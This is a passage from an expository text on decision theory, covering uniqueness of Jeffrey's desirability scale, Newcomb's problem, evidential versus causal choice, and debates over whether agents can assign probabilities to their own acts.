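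A coin toss does not by itself show which scale is correct. Suppose one way to get the good or bad outcome is a toss that brings good on heads and bad on tails. At even odds, the toss is worth 0.25 on the original scale, so the agent prefers it to neutral. On the new scale, a fair toss would be worth 0, the same as neutral. But the transformation also changes the probabilities of heads and tails in this toss to 2/3 and 1/3, which makes the toss worth 0.22 and predicts the same preference. If heads brought bad instead, the new probability of heads would be 1/3. The new scale thus describes an agent that thinks a coin is more likely to land on whichever side brings good. An observer can exclude that description only by assuming, as in the standard gamble, that the agent gives heads the same probability whatever the prizes are.

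### When ordinary uniqueness returns

The possible values of c depend on the range of desirabilities, because c·d + e must be positive for every proposition. Suppose the agent also gives tiny probabilities to outcomes with desirabilities of 10 and -10, balanced so that T stays at 0. Then c must lie between -0.1 and 0.1, and the ratio of the gaps in the example must lie between about 1.7 and 2.3. If desirability has no limit in either direction, c must be exactly 0. The probabilities are then unique, and desirability is determined up to a positive affine transformation, as utility is in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

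Having no limit in one direction is not enough. If desirability is unlimited only upward, c can still be positive, and some positive values turn the scale into one with limits at both ends. An infinitely long scale therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anything is extremely desirable.

It is also hard to tell from an agent's preferences whether its desirability scale is unlimited in both directions. Broome notes that an agent with such a scale cannot have a best or worst proposition, but that agents with limited scales can lack them too. Jeffrey gave an exact condition for an unlimited scale, which Broome finds hard to grasp intuitively.

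Theories with freely constructed lotteries don't allow unlimited utilities, because of the St Petersburg paradox. If outcomes could have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit, someone could construct a lottery that gives the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. Each outcome adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Jeffrey's agent doesn't have to evaluate this lottery, since nobody can attach chosen probabilities to the propositions in his theory.

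### Acts as evidence

The averaging formula uses the probability of an outcome given the act, even when the act does nothing to bring about the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, this leads to a disputed recommendation. A predictor offers an agent a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that one, and nothing if she expected it to take both. Suppose she is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever option the agent takes.

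If every dollar is worth the same, taking only the closed box has a value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 under Jeffrey's formula. Taking both has a value of 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes. It recommends taking both boxes, because that gains $1,000 whether or not the $1,000,000 is already in the closed box.

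The disagreement affects the measurement of rewards. Suppose an observer wants to place B on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. The agent can either take B for certain or open a sealed box. A predictor put A in the box if he expected the agent to open it, and C otherwise. He is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever option the agent chooses. The agent is indifferent between the two options.

An evidential agent uses the probability of finding A given that it opens the box, so its utility for B is 0.8. A causal agent uses its probability that A is already in the box. If it thinks that it is as likely to open the box as not, this probability is

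0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

and its utility for B is 0.5. If it thinks that it has only a 10 per cent chance of opening the box, the probability is 0.26, and so is the utility. The same indifference therefore implies different scales, even if the observer knows exactly how reliable the predictor is. Offering the agent Newcomb's problem as well would help to show which kind of agent it is.

The tradeoff method has the same weakness. In the earlier example of moral hazard, the steps of the sequence shrank because the agent's effort made success more likely with one gamble than with the other. An evidential agent's steps would shrink in the same way if its choice of gamble were evidence of success to the same degree but didn't affect it. A causal agent's steps would then stay equal, as long as its probability of success didn't change between questions. Sealing the result beforehand prevents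 the agent from influencing it, but the agent's choice can still be evidence of the result, just as it is evidence of what the closed box contains in Newcomb's problem.

Broome defends Jeffrey's theory as an account of how good things are, while accepting that it may be wrong about what to do. In his example, two self-interested twins who think alike each choose to act nice or nasty. Both get 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If they differ, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one 0. Each twin therefore gets more by being nasty, whatever the other does. But if the chance that they act alike is r, Jeffrey's formula gives being nice a value of 5r and being nasty a value of r + 7(1 - r), so being nice has the higher value when r is above 7/11. Broome thinks that a twin should act nasty, but that she would have good reason to be pleased to learn that she was going to act nice.

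An observer therefore has to decide whether to record what an agent chooses or what it would be glad to learn, because the two can conflict. Bolker's theorem needs preferences between all the propositions the agent considers. Choices alone could not supply these preferences, because no one can choose many of the propositions, such as rain tomorrow. A causal agent can still use Jeffrey's framework. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* separates the framework, in which acts have probabilities, from the rule for choosing an act, and points out that the rule can be evidential or causal.

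### Whether an agent can predict its own choice

Jeffrey's formula divides by the probability of the act. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options it is deliberating about. If they are right, the conditional probabilities that Jeffrey defines as ratios do not exist.

Spohn's argument concerns bets. Suppose an agent prefers another act to A, but would do A for a gain of more than 4 units. It would accept a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if it does A, since it could then do A and gain 5. It would refuse a bet that costs 4 and pays 6, because it would gain only 2 by doing A, although the ratio of price to prize is the same. This ratio normally reveals a probability, because an agent will pay up to 60 per cent of the prize for a bet on an event that it considers 60 per cent likely. But whether an agent accepts a bet on its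 own act depends on the size of the gain.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) considers an agent that prefers A to B and can also bet on doing A. It can take the bet and then do A, so it should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. If this willingness measures its probability of doing A, that probability is 1. Levi holds that an option is open only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility, so B would no longer be an option. Only the options a rational agent would choose would remain, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to exclude. Levi claims only that probabilities for one's own options are useless in deliberation, not that they are incoherent.

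Rabinowicz argues instead, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, that bets are a bad way to measure these probabilities, because offering one gives the agent a new reason to act and so changes the probability that the observer wanted to measure. He concludes that the bets don't show that the agent lacks such probabilities. He adds that the probabilities can be useful, for example by letting an agent spend little time on an unattractive option that it is unlikely to choose. *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) likewise argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

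The main question is whether a probability has to guide bets. Levi thinks a probability has no function in deliberation if it can't be used to calculate expected values. This objection is weaker if a probability measures how strongly the agent believes something and betting is only one sign of that belief. Levi also accepts that an agent can assign probabilities to its future choices. On his view, then, someone who is 70 per cent confident of voting for a proposal tomorrow must give up this probability when the time comes to decide, even without learning anything new about the vote. Rabinowicz's position avoids this odd consequence.

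Rabinowicz also describes a bet that wouldn't change the agent's motives. The agent agrees to a price for a bet that it will do A, and the other party then decides whether the agent has to buy or sell the bet. If the bet pays 10 and the agent thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of doing A, it expects to break even on either side at a price of 6. At any other price, it would expect to lose money on one side. A very cautious agent with no idea which side it will get would therefore agree only to 6. Rabinowicz admits that agents usually have some idea which side they will get, and doesn't expect the procedure to work in practice.

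Another reply is to drop the probabilities of acts and keep those of outcomes given acts, which are the only probabilities an evidential agent needs to compare its options. Rabinowicz points out that this would require weaker axioms than Jeffrey's, and that the agent's other probabilities can still imply probabilities for acts. In the example of the sealed box, the agent gives A an 80 per cent chance of being there if it opens the box and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. If it also gives itself an 80 per cent chance of opening the box if A is in it and a 20 per cent chance if C is, then only a 0.5 probability of opening the box fits all four figures.

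A more serious difficulty arises when an agent is sure that it will do A. The alternatives then have probability zero, so the averaging formula leaves their desirability undefined. The agent could still say that A is better than its alternatives, but it couldn't say which of them is second best. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, recommends taking conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios, so that they exist even for acts the agent is sure it won't do.

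### Adding judgements of likelihood

Joyce also proposes a way to restore a unique scale. The agent ranks propositions twice, once by preference and once by likelihood. The likelihood ranking contains only comparisons, such as "rain is more likely than snow". If each ranking satisfies its own axioms and the two fit together in the right way, the agent's probabilities are unique, and its utilities are unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

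In the example with three outcomes, such comparisons narrow the possible values of c. For any permitted c, with a, b and e as before, the probability of neutral stays at 0.4, while that of bad is 0.4 × (1 - 0.5c). If the agent judges neutral and bad equally likely, c must be 0, and the 2:1 ratio of the gaps is correct. If it judges only that bad is more likely than good, c must be below 0.5 and the ratio above 1:1.

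Joyce's full theorem uses rankings under a supposition, such as how likely A is supposing that the agent opens the predictor's sealed box. It covers both an evidential version, in which the agent treats the supposition as something it has learned, and a causal version, in which the agent considers only what the act would bring about. The agent's answers can show which version applies. Under that supposition, an evidential agent judges A more likely than heads on a fair coin, whereas the causal agent that gave its own two options equal chances judges A and heads equally likely.

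The drawback is that preferences are no longer the only evidence. Joyce accepts this, and considers it a mistake to derive the laws of rational belief from those of rational desire. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue more generally that even a unique set of numbers shows only how an observer can represent an agent's preferences. For example, an observer can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller even though it isn't one.

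The likelihood judgements must also be the ones the agent acts on, as with the models' estimates in the contract experiment. If the agent in the example acts on the original probabilities but reports that good and bad are equally likely, the observer will record equal gaps instead of the correct 2:1 ratio.
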